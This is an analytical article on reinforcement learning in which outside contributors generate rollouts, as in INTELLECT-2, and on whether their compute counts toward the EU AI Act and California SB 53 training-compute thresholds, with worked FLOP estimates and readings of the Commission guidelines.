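# Who Is Responsible for the Training Compute When Others Generate a Model's Rollouts?

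## How can one party train a model on rollouts that others compute?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after pre-training, when a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. "Reasoning" models write out long chains of working before they answer, and most learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

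Generating rollouts takes a great deal of computing, which can happen on machines the developer doesn't own. In 2025 several organisations began to let outsiders do it, from hobbyists with gaming graphics cards to operators who earn cryptocurrency for the work. This complicates rules that took shape at about the same time in the European Union and California, which attach duties to a model once the computation used to train it passes a set amount. When outsiders do much of the computing, it is unclear whether their share counts towards the total, who is responsible for that total, and how anyone would learn the figure.

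### The loop

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training changes them. In reinforcement learning, the current version of the model is called the *policy*. One iteration of the training loop works as follows.

1. The policy receives a task, say a mathematics problem, and writes an answer one token (a short fragment of text) at a time. It usually makes several separate attempts at the same task.
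2. A checker gives each attempt a reward. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one; in programming it runs the code against tests. One complete attempt with its reward is a *rollout*.
3. The *trainer*, the group of machines that updates the weights, compares the attempts at each task with one another. If four out of sixteen succeeded, it shifts the weights towards those four and away from the other twelve. If all sixteen succeeded, or all failed, the comparison yields nothing to learn from.
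4. The new weights go out to the machines that generate attempts, and the next turn begins.

LMSYS (2026) describes the loop of its training system Miles in nearly the same way, but includes the scoring in the first stage. SemiAnalysis explains that, unlike in pre-training, the dataset supplies only the prompts, so the system has to generate its own training signal. A rollout is therefore both the output of an ordinary run of the model and data for training it.

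In the notation of *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), a policy with weights $\theta_n$ produces rollouts $(x_n, y_n)$. The trainer computes a gradient $g_n$ from these rollouts and subtracts it from the weights to get the next policy, $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - g_n$. If these steps run strictly in turn, the generating machines stand idle until $\theta_{n+1}$ arrives. Usually, they instead keep generating with the old weights while the trainer prepares the new ones, so the trainer always learns from the rollouts of a slightly older policy. Senghaas and colleagues' system even changes the weights partway through a rollout, so several successive policies can each write part of it.

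### Why generation travels better than weight updates

Machines that share the work of updating a model's weights must keep their copies synchronized. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives a pre-training example in which each machine takes four seconds to process a batch of text, and merging all the machines' corrections to the weights over the public internet takes sixty. The machines then do useful work for four seconds in every sixty-four, or 6.25% of the time.

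A machine that generates rollouts does not need its neighbours in this way. It needs a recent copy of the policy and a task, and it sends back text and a reward. Kryś and colleagues write that pre-training uses one forward pass (running the model) for each backward pass (working out a correction), while reinforcement learning can easily use a thousand. Generation also needs less memory, because a trainer must hold gradients and other bookkeeping alongside the weights and a generator does not. They write that a single high-end Apple desktop can run a model with 671 billion weights.

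The contrast is one of degree, because outsiders can share the updating too. Newer methods let machines merge their corrections once every 500 steps instead of every step, which raises useful time above 97% in the same example. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes a 72-billion-parameter model that about 20 separate peers pre-trained together. However, each peer contributed eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, much more hardware than generating rollouts requires.

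### INTELLECT-2

In May 2025 Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds tools for training over the internet, released INTELLECT-2. The company's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) describes it as the first 32-billion-parameter model trained with globally distributed reinforcement learning. The company started with QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team that had already been through a round of reinforcement learning, rather than pre-training its own. It then trained the model further on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks.

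*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Prime Intellect kept the trainer and the validators, the machines that check incoming rollouts, on a cluster it trusted. Anyone else could supply the machines that generated the rollouts. According to Prime Intellect's launch post for *INTELLECT-2*, four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough to take part.

A contributor installed Prime Intellect's software, which registered the machine and waited for an invitation from a central orchestrator. The machine then downloaded the policy and began to generate rollouts. A formula assigned its problems based on its address, the current step and the number of files it had already submitted, so that contributors could not choose easy ones. Validators sampled files and checked each one for signs that the right policy had produced it. Accepted files went to the trainer,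 and a machine was expelled if one of its files was rejected. Contributors chose when to join and what hardware to use, but Prime Intellect decided almost everything else. That makes it the *coordinator* for legal purposes, meaning the party that sets the tasks, accepts or rejects the rollouts and controls the updated weights.

In each round of INTELLECT-2's training, the trainer made eight updates from 4,096 rollouts, sixteen attempts at each of 256 problems. Broadcasting the new 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average, at roughly 590 megabits per second. In the shorter of the two main experiments, another 22 minutes passed before enough checked rollouts had come back to fill a batch. A full batch therefore arrived about 36 minutes after the broadcast of the weights that produced it began. The trainer needed only about 22 minutes for its own work in a round, so it had moved on to newer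 weights by then, and INTELLECT-2 learned from rollouts generated by weights two or more steps old.

Before the main run, the team repeated an earlier training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and the rewards rose just as they did with no lag. This is good evidence that staleness does no harm with small models and short lags, but weaker evidence for larger models or longer lags.

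The finished model improved only a little on its base. Its score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, while its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Kryś and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, and they leave open whether the distributed set-up was the cause. INTELLECT-2 shows convincingly that this division of labour is feasible, but much less convincingly that it is worthwhile.

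### Volunteers, paid nodes and peers

INTELLECT-2 comes closest to a volunteer effort under a coordinator. The label doesn't fit perfectly because the report describes rewards for valid batches and penalties for bad ones, though it gives no rate of pay.

Templar Research's *grail-v0* relies on paying participants to generate rollouts. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that gives participants identities and incentives. "Miners" generate rollouts, validators check them, and one central trainer updates the model, which in the main experiment was a small one of 1.5 billion parameters. Each round of work, or window, lasts about six minutes. A miner's reward rises with the fourth power of its share of the valid rollouts, so doubling its output multiplies its reward weight by sixteen, and splitting the same output evenly between two accounts cuts the combined weight to an eighth. Miners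 therefore have an incentive to operate at scale. One A100, an older data-centre chip, produced about 128 rollouts per window with the standard software, while the top miner produced more than 7,000.

Volunteers and paid miners both generate rollouts for a single model that somebody else controls. Gensyn, another start-up, removed the central trainer. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Passamani Andrade et al., 2025) describes a method in which each participant trains its own small model, partly on rollouts that the others share as plain text. This produces many separate models and no common policy.

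For assigning legal duties, it is more useful to ask who ends up holding the updated weights than whether the training was "decentralised", a word that does not distinguish these cases. Kryś and colleagues want to reserve it for training on community machines "without a central coordinating entity", which would exclude both INTELLECT-2 and Grail. Yet both teams use the word, and Kryś and colleagues themselves describe INTELLECT-2 as post-trained "in a decentralised manner".

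### Which runs still use outside machines

Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster. In June 2025, its *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) invited anyone to contribute computing to a dataset of worked solutions, rather than to a training run, and announced that another distributed reinforcement learning run would follow. But the company trained INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model released later that year, over two months on one cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips with internal links of 400 gigabits per second.

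Although Prime Intellect moved the generators in-house, Senghaas and colleagues still ran them on separate chips from the trainer, and they note that the design extends directly to several clusters. Little in the architecture would stop Prime Intellect from moving the generators back outside.

Gensyn did use outside contributors, and thousands of community members' machines joined its 2025 demonstration. Gensyn's documentation now marks the *RL Swarm* system as paused, with no official swarms running, though it directs visitors to swarms that community members run themselves.

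Grail used outside miners too, and its developers report that they also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a Bittensor test network. The project belongs to Covenant AI, the organisation behind the 72-billion-parameter model that Clark describes. The TAO Daily, a trade site, was still reporting Grail's progress in February 2026. In April Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, which Grail had relied on for its miners' identities and rewards. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder called the network's promise of having no single controller "a lie".

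Among these runs, the largest model trained on outsiders' rollouts has 32 billion parameters, and its bigger successor was trained without them. The arrangement works, but at the end of 2026 leading models are not trained this way. The legal question is worth settling mainly because the practice could grow. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take a growing share of training compute and think this will allow distributed training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

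### Compute thresholds

The law measures training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a duty or a legal presumption applies. Kryś and colleagues explain that such thresholds rest on the assumption that the amount of computation roughly tracks what a model can do and so helps regulators target the riskiest models.

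| Threshold | Source | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | European Commission guidelines of July 2025 on the EU AI Act | Indicates a "general-purpose" model, if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Creates a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. |
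| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. One with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. |

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ FLOP, but its duties start only on 1 January 2027.

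The lower European figure is an indication of what kind of model the Commission is dealing with, while the higher one creates a presumption that the provider may try to rebut. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties in the table's top row, unless the model poses systemic risk. This helps projects like INTELLECT-2, which publish their weights.

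All of these rules apply to a provider or a developer and call for one number. A company that owns a data centre or rents chips from a cloud firm can base that number on its machine hours or its invoices. The evasion that worries Kryś and colleagues also involves a single actor, who splits a training run among several cloud providers to avoid detection, leaving the authorities to reconstruct the run.

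INTELLECT-2 fits less well, though nobody hid anything. The contributors did about four times as much computing as the trainer, on hardware that Prime Intellect did not need to own or lease. The report's acknowledgements list eighteen of them, most by online handle. In SYNTHETIC-2, even a developer's rented machines are harder to distinguish from a stranger's, because one of the two ways to take part was to rent chips from Prime Intellect and contribute them to its own run.

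## How much of the computing do the contributors do?

INTELLECT-2's contributors did about 82% of the run's computing, by the developers' count. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generating rollouts took on average 4.5 times as many FLOP as updating the weights, and 4.5 parts out of 5.5 is 82%. Elsewhere they put the ratio at roughly four to one, which gives about 80%. A simple estimate from the model's size suggests a much lower share. The larger the contributors' share, the more of a run's total depends on how rollouts are treated.

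### The cost of a token

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. A *dense* model uses every weight to process every token. A dense model with $P$ weights (also called parameters) therefore performs about $P$ multiplications and $P$ additions, or about $2P$ FLOP, for each token it generates.

Learning from a token takes more arithmetic. The trainer first runs the token through the model, using another $2P$. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating how the result depends on each layer's inputs and on each weight. These two calculations each take about as much arithmetic as the forward run, so the total is about $6P$.

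Reflection, an AI company, uses the same $6P$ approximation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on its open-weight model Beam. Beam is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the weights for each token, so $P$ is the 23.4 billion active weights, out of 501.3 billion in total. The approximation leaves out the core of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That step was about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's pre-training, and its share grows as texts get longer.

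If the contributors generate $G$ tokens and the trainer learns from $T$ tokens, then

$$\frac{\text{generation}}{\text{updating}} = \frac{2PG}{6PT} = \frac{G}{3T}.$$

The contributors' share of the computing does not depend on the model's size. If the trainer uses every generated token once, $G = T$ and generation takes a third as much computing as updating, so the contributors do only 25% of the total. For a 32-billion-parameter model and a rollout of 10,000 tokens, generation takes 6.4×10¹⁴ FLOP and updating takes 1.9×10¹⁵.

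This is compatible with Kryś and colleagues' remark that reinforcement learning can easily use a thousand forward passes for each backward pass. A model needs a separate forward pass for every token it writes, while the trainer can process a finished rollout in one pass. Ten thousand single-token passes take about as much arithmetic as one pass over ten thousand tokens.

### What raises the contributors' share

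The contributors' share rises when they generate tokens that the trainer never uses. Making sixteen attempts at each task instead of one doesn't raise their share if the trainer uses them all, because generation and updating both increase sixteenfold.

Contributors waste computing when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, because the trainer can't use that group. In their launch post for INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues say they filter out such groups and have the contributors keep generating until there is a full batch of useful ones.

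Suppose the policy solves a task with probability $s$ and makes $k$ independent attempts. The group is useful unless every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so the probability that it is useful is

$$q = 1 - s^k - (1-s)^k.$$

If all rollouts are about equally long and the trainer uses each useful one once, the ratio of generation to updating becomes $1/(3q)$. With sixteen attempts per task, the formula gives these values:

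| Chance of solving the task | Useful groups | Generation ÷ updating | Contributors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost all | 0.33 | 25% |
| 5% | 56% | 0.60 | 37% |
| 1% | 15% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 4.3 | 81% |

Very easy tasks waste as much computing as very hard ones, since a group of attempts is as likely to be useful at a 99% chance of success as at a 1% chance. More attempts per task can reduce the contributors' share. At a 5% chance of success, a group of four attempts is useful only 19% of the time, which makes the ratio 1.8, compared with 0.60 for a larger group.

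Coordinators discard rollouts for other reasons too. When training INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues dropped any rollout whose tokens came from more than eight successive policies. Reflection dropped rollouts that ran past a deadline.

### Testing the 4.5 figure

By the formula, generation takes 4.5 times as much compute as updating when 13.5 tokens are generated for every token the trainer uses. INTELLECT-2's trainer learned from 4,096 rollouts per round and used each once. If discarded rollouts were about as long as the others, the contributors would have had to generate about 55,000 per round to reach that ratio, and more than nine in ten groups would have been useless.

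That is possible but extreme. In the training plots, the policy solves between about 50% and 68% of its tasks on average. If those plots include the discarded groups, the policy must have either always solved or always failed nearly every problem. Some problems were probably like this, because the team had screened for difficulty with a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model. But the run also penalised answers that missed a requested length, so two attempts would rarely have earned exactly the same total reward. The filter could have discarded many groups only if it excluded this penalty, and Jaghouar and colleagues don't specify whether it did.

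The trainer's extra work widens the gap. To save memory, it recalculated intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes about another $2P$ per token. It also recomputed every token's probability because the generating software's values were not numerically stable, adding a further $2P$ and bringing the total to $10P$ per trained token. At that rate, a ratio of 4.5 would require 22.5 generated tokens for each one used.

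Jaghouar and colleagues give the ratio in FLOP but do not explain how they measured it. They may have calculated it from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes parameter-based estimates, like the one above, from hardware-based ones. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their *utilisation*, the fraction of that peak speed they reach.

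Utilisation is usually much lower for generation than for training. A chip that generates text must keep fetching the model's weights from memory. According to *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, this traffic is the main limit on the chip's speed, so much of its capacity for arithmetic sits idle. Suppose the trainer ran at 40% of its peak speed and the contributors' machines at 3%. If the team ignored utilisation, it would calculate a ratio of contributors' computing to the trainer's of 4.5, when the true ratio was about one third.

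Beam's pre-training, which involved no outside contributors, shows how large this error can be. Reflection used 6,144 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25×10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 21.9 days. At full speed they would have performed 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Only 77% of the time went into work that Reflection kept, and the chips averaged 18% of their peak speed, which brings the figure down to 3.6×10²⁴. The parameter-based estimate is 6 × 23.4 billion weights × 23.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3×10²⁴. Without the adjustments for lost time and utilisation, the hardware count would be almost eight times the parameter-based estimate instead of within 10% of it.

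INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5 more likely comes from counting hardware, because that explanation requires only an ordinary difference in utilisation. The team certainly discarded some rollouts, though, so the true ratio was probably above the minimum. The contributors may have supplied four-fifths of the computing capacity but done a much smaller share of the arithmetic.

### How big was INTELLECT-2?

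Jaghouar and colleagues do not give a total for the run, but their settings allow a rough estimate based on the number of rounds and the average length of a rollout.

The training plots for the main run in the *INTELLECT 2 Technical Report*, another copy of the same paper, extend to about 350 steps. The plots don't show whether a step is a full round of 4,096 rollouts or one of the eight updates within it. A full round fits the timetable better, because 350 rounds at 21 minutes each take about five days, and the team spent two weeks on all its runs.

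The mean length can be estimated from the penalty for missing the requested length. Target lengths in the main run ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens and averaged 6,000. The policy lost 0.0003 points for each token above or below the target. The plotted penalties lie between about 0.56 and 0.66, so it missed by roughly 2,000 tokens on average. The mean length was therefore between about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

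At the higher length, the trainer learned from 350 × 4,096 × 8,000 tokens, or about 1.15×10¹⁰. At $6P$ per token, the updates took 2.2×10²¹ FLOP. If generation took 4.5 times as much, the whole run took about 1.2×10²² FLOP. This is a high estimate. If the plotted steps were single updates, the total would be an eighth as large.

Even the high estimate is tiny compared with the computing used to train the base model. QwQ-32B is based on Qwen2.5, which the Qwen team pre-trained on about 18 trillion tokens. Pre-training a model of this size on that many tokens takes about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as the INTELLECT-2 run. The run alone used about an eighth of the lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP, and less than 1/800 of 10²⁵. Adding the base model brings the total to about a third of 10²⁵, whether or not the contributors' work is counted.

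### Generation in other runs

Developers of other recent systems also report that generation takes most of the resources, but they generally count chips or time instead of FLOP. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, says that a run for a 32-billion-parameter model used 20 machines for generation and eight for training. The training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. The team estimates that generation used about five times as much chip time as training for this model, and 14 times as much for a 7-billion-parameter model.

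The second estimate is based on seven machines generating rollouts and two training the model for about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the larger model gives ten rather than five, so ratios like these are best treated as rough.

Some teams instead use more chips to update the model than to generate rollouts. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains AI agents on several kinds of task at once, used 64 chips for updates and 32 to 40 for rollouts in its first stage.

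The contributors' share is highest when measured by elapsed time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a programming model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. Longer answers raise generation's share of the time because a model writes one token after another, and in these runs the trainer waited for the longest answer in each batch. They do not raise generation's share of the FLOP in the same way, because the trainer must also process the extra tokens.

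| Run | Quantity compared | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
| *Maco-RL*, first stage | chips | 33–38% |
| INTELLECT-3 (Senghaas and colleagues) | machines | 73% |
| Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | chips | 80–84% |
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | chip time in use | about 83% |
| *Olmo 3*, 7 billion parameters | chip time in use | about 93% |
| Mathematics model in *History Rhymes* | elapsed time | 91% |

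The share of computing spent on generating rollouts varies between runs. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists factors that affect it, including the size of the model, the task, the number of attempts, the spread of answer lengths and the resources needed to check answers. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least half the training time for a small model of 1.5 billion parameters at larger batch sizes.

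### An example with larger numbers

INTELLECT-2 was too small for its rollouts to affect any threshold, so consider a hypothetical run of 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand contributors use 1.23×10²⁴ FLOP, in equal shares, to generate the rollouts, and the coordinator uses the other 0.27×10²⁴ for updates. The contributors' share is the 82% that Jaghouar and colleagues reported, which this example assumes is a share of FLOP.

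Such a run would probably be larger than Beam's, which Reflection believes was among the largest reinforcement learning runs by any open lab. Beam's run produced over 100 million rollouts. If we assume an average of 50,000 tokens per rollout, generating them took about 2.3×10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the amount in the example.

Each of the thousand contributors performs 1.23×10²¹ FLOP, which would take about 26 days on eight chips like Beam's running at 3% of their peak speed. These contributors are more like small data-centre operators than hobbyists with gaming cards.

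In case A, the coordinator starts from a base model that took 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP to train, about as much as QwQ-32B's pre-training. In case B, the base model took 9.0×10²⁴ FLOP. The reinforcement learning is the same in both cases.

| Amounts in 10²⁴ FLOP | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.50 | 9.00 |
| Coordinator's updates | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| **Total without rollouts** | **3.77** | **9.27** |
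| Contributors' rollouts | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| **Total with rollouts** | **5.00** | **10.50** |

Both totals in case A are well below 10²⁵ FLOP. In case B, the rollouts raise the total from just below that figure to just above it. The case B result depends on the high generation share. If the rollouts took only a third as much compute as the updates, they would add 0.09×10²⁴ FLOP, and the case B total would be only 9.36×10²⁴ FLOP.

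## Do rollouts count as training compute under the law?

Under EU rules, private rollouts almost certainly count towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. This is less clear for rollouts that the coordinator publishes, or for the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. California's law expressly counts reinforcement learning but has no separate rule about generated data.

The European rules cover computing that produces training data, and rollouts are data that the trainer learns from. A coordinator might still object that generating a rollout is inference, the ordinary running of a model, rather than training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) does find that the EU threshold and comparable British and American instruments do not address inference, but the paper is about computing that makes a finished model more capable in use, for example by letting it reason for longer.

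### Two definitions in one annex

Article 51 of the EU AI Act applies its 10²⁵ threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes this as computation across activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. It gives pre-training, synthetic data generation (using a model to produce data) and fine-tuning as examples, but doesn't mention rollouts.

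The detail is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Paragraph 118 gives "training compute" two meanings:

- For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model".
- For a model with systemic risk, and for working out whether a model belongs in that class, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model.

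The narrow definition therefore applies to the 10²³ figure and the cumulative definition to the 10²⁵ figure, so a provider may need to calculate both totals for the same model.

Under the general rule in paragraph 119, providers should include in the cumulative total "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Everything in the narrow total should therefore also be in the cumulative total.

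Under paragraph 120, if a provider trains a model on synthetic data that the public cannot access, the training compute includes the forward passes that generated that data, including those for data the provider threw away. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the provider had to generate them all to find those ten.

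Rollouts fit this description well, since a model writes them and the trainer learns from them. The general rule would still apply even if "synthetic data" ordinarily means a dataset prepared in advance, as one could argue, so that reading would hardly help the coordinator. Reinforcement learning would have nothing to learn from without rollouts, so their compute contributes to whatever capabilities the run produces. Who owns the machines makes no difference under this part of the annex.

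### The status of the text

The passages on counting are paragraphs 118 to 122 of the document, but paragraphs 15 and 28 refer to paragraphs 115 and 116 for the two definitions. Those numbers are probably left over from an earlier draft.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not appear to have changed in 2026. The official download page dates them 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates them 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10²³ criterion, so these dates look like mistakes. The EU did amend the AI Act itself in 2026, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, but none of the changes Mayer Brown describes concerns the compute threshold.

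The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission writes that it will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, so for now its reading matters most in practice.

### Discarded rollouts and the exclusions

The rule on discarded data could have a large effect in reinforcement learning. If INTELLECT-2's reported ratio of 4.5 measures FLOP, about 93% of the contributors' computing produced rollouts that the coordinator discarded, and all of that 93% would count towards the cumulative total.

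The Commission's example covers only the selection of good samples, but coordinators discard rollouts for several reasons. Groups in which every attempt earned the same reward closely match the example, because nobody can tell beforehand which groups will be useful. A rollout that arrives too late is less similar, since the coordinator never compared it with anything, but "discarded data" still describes it. The case for excluding compute from the count is strongest for rollouts that validators reject because the contributor ran the wrong model, since that compute was never a step towards the training data.

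Paragraph 122's list of computation that providers need not count includes "experiments in synthetic data generation that fail and whose results are discarded", because only the researchers learn from them. Another rule requires providers to count discarded samples. The difference seems to be whether the work produced any of the data that trained the model. A coordinator who abandons a whole run and starts again can probably leave out the abandoned rollouts, but one who filters rollouts within a successful run cannot leave out the rejected ones.

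Other exclusions affect the rest of the training loop:

- **Evaluations.** Running the policy on test problems purely to measure it doesn't count. INTELLECT-2's validators are harder to classify, because they checked the contributors' work rather than the model's ability. Their checks look more like diagnosis than training, but the annex does not mention them.
- **Reward models.** Some runs use a second model to score attempts that no simple checker can judge. The compute for training that model doesn't count. The exclusion doesn't extend to running it, so the general rule probably covers the scoring itself.
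- **Recomputation.** INTELLECT-2's trainer recalculated intermediate results to save memory, and paragraph 122 excludes exactly this. It does not exclude the trainer's other extra pass, which recalculated each token's probability for numerical reasons. The trainer's legal total would then be about $8P$ per token, instead of the $10P$ it actually performed.

A further exclusion, for publicly accessible synthetic data, could remove the rollouts altogether.

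### Do rollouts contribute "directly" to updates?

For the 10²⁵ threshold, it makes little difference whether private rollouts contribute to updates directly or only supply data for them, because the cumulative total includes them either way. The distinction can matter for the 10²³ figure. Suppose a small model took 9.5×10²² FLOP to pre-train, and a later round of reinforcement learning took 0.2×10²² for updates and 0.9×10²² for rollouts. Its narrow total is 9.7×10²² without the rollouts and 10.6×10²² with them, which exceeds 10²³.

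Three features of the text suggest that rollouts don't contribute directly. First, the Commission wrote two definitions, which implies that the cumulative one covers something extra, most likely generated data. Second, the rule about forward passes for synthetic data applies only to the cumulative total. Third, the Commission's standard formula for training compute multiplies the number of "full passes" by the compute used in each, and a full pass consists of a forward pass and a backward pass, while generation has no backward pass. This third point is weak because the Commission offers the formula as an example of how to estimate compute, not as a definition of what to count.

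An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), gives some support to both sides. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The draft separated activities carried out "as part of the training" from those "directly feeding into" it. Its example of feeding into training was synthetic data generation, but it listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the rewards reflect people's preferences, as part of the training. A model in that kind of training usually generates its own attempts, so the draft does not settle which category the generation belongs in. Both categories counted toward the draft's cumulative total, so the distinction did not affect the total at that stage.

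The better argument for counting rollouts as direct is the origin of the phrase. Erben and colleagues also base their definition on computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", and they belonged to a pool of experts whose input the Commission considered when it wrote the guidelines. They explicitly treat computation that creates inputs from the model's current state as a direct contribution. If the Commission meant the same thing by the phrase, fresh rollouts fall within the narrow definition.

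This is only suggestive, because the Commission departed from the experts' advice elsewhere. Rollouts that the trainer uses probably count towards the 10²³ figure, but it is less clear whether discarded ones do. The answer matters less here than at 10²⁵, because the 10²³ figure is only an indication. A model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks is a general-purpose model even if its training compute falls below that figure.

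### What if the coordinator publishes the rollouts?

According to paragraph 122, providers need not count compute used to generate synthetic data "which is publicly accessible". Many distributed projects already publish their weights and code, so they could easily publish the rollouts too. In hypothetical case B, publishing them would reduce the counted total from 10.5×10²⁴ FLOP to 9.27×10²⁴, just below the threshold, without changing the model.

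The wording favours the coordinator. The exclusion has no condition about who generated the data, why, or whether the provider knows its origin. Paragraph 120 is consistent with this, since it requires providers to count generation only when the data is *not* publicly accessible. A coordinator could even argue that it need not publish the discarded rollouts, because paragraph 120 applies only if the data used for training is private. The Commission has announced that it will enforce the Act according to these guidelines, so a coordinator who relied on their plain wording could reasonably complain if the Commission ignored it.

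The Commission's reason for the exclusion weighs against applying it to a coordinator's own rollouts. It writes that such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". A developer who collects text from the web has this problem, because other people's models wrote some of it, but a coordinator who assigned the tasks, checked the files and knows which policy generated each one does not. The April 2025 draft had no exclusion for public data and instead let providers make reasonable estimates for synthetic data from third parties. The later exclusion looks like a simpler answer to the same difficulty.

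Recital 111 also counts synthetic data generation toward training compute, with no exception for public data. A recital is not an operative rule, but it is part of the legislation, whereas the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of it. The threshold's purpose is another reason to count the compute used to generate public rollouts, because training compute is a proxy for capability, and publishing rollouts does not make a model trained on them less capable.

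The answer may depend on whether rollouts contribute directly. If they do, paragraph 119 requires the coordinator to include them in the cumulative total, whether or not it publishes them. If it left them out, the cumulative total could be smaller than the narrow one, which would make little sense. If rollouts merely supply data, this problem doesn't arise and the exclusion applies more naturally. The coordinator could reply that a specific exclusion normally overrides a general rule. That is a serious argument, but it would mean the Commission intended to allow a cumulative total smaller than the narrow one.

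Providers must estimate their total compute before pre-training, monitor it afterwards, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. A coordinator that releases its rollouts at the end of a run may by then have met the threshold and owed a notification. Its case would be stronger if it released each rollout as it arrived. Even then, rollouts shared among the members of a swarm might not be "publicly accessible", a term the annex does not define.

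A coordinator should probably count its own rollouts even after publishing them, because the purpose of the rule seems to outweigh its wording here. But the exclusion is worded broadly enough that a court could disagree. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that limits the exclusion to data the provider did not generate or commission.

### The Joint Research Centre study's test

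Erben and colleagues offer a test that does not depend on whether data is public. They note that researchers have no consensus on what cumulative compute should include, and they propose two questions for any doubtful technique:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's weights?
2. Does it create model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question covers work that is part of one model's training, not work that produces a resource other developers could use equally well.

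Erben and colleagues' clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, the program used its neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search found a better move than the network would have chosen alone, and the network then learned to imitate that choice. The researchers estimate that the search took about 5.4×10¹³ FLOP per move, while training on the result took about 10¹¹. By that estimate, the search used 99.8% of the total compute.

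Erben and colleagues count all of AlphaGo Zero's self-play compute as training compute. The network's state at the time shaped each search, and they argue that the resulting positions would be much less useful for training a different network. Reinforcement learning for language models has the same structure. They also include the compute for the many continuations that the search examined but that were never played. By analogy, rollouts that the coordinator generates and then filters out should count too.

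They treat reusable data differently. Their example is the preference tuning of Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. For a set of prompts, the developers collected answers from other models and from the model they were about to train. Another model graded the answers. The developers then paired better answers with worse ones and trained their model to prefer the better ones.

Erben and colleagues count the compute used for the final training and for the passes in which a frozen copy of the model calculates how likely it was to give each answer. They classify the answers as reusable synthetic data, even when the model in training wrote them, and don't count the compute used to generate them. They conclude more generally that compute used to generate synthetic data should not count under their test, though they acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting it.

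The model's own answers in the Tülu case closely resemble rollouts because they are also scored attempts by the model that will learn from them. The main difference is that the developers collected them before the tuning began, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept generating new games as it improved. The test seems to depend more on this feedback between generation and training than on whether anyone could reuse the data. Other developers could reuse a correct solution to a mathematics problem, and could probably learn something from AlphaGo Zero's games too.

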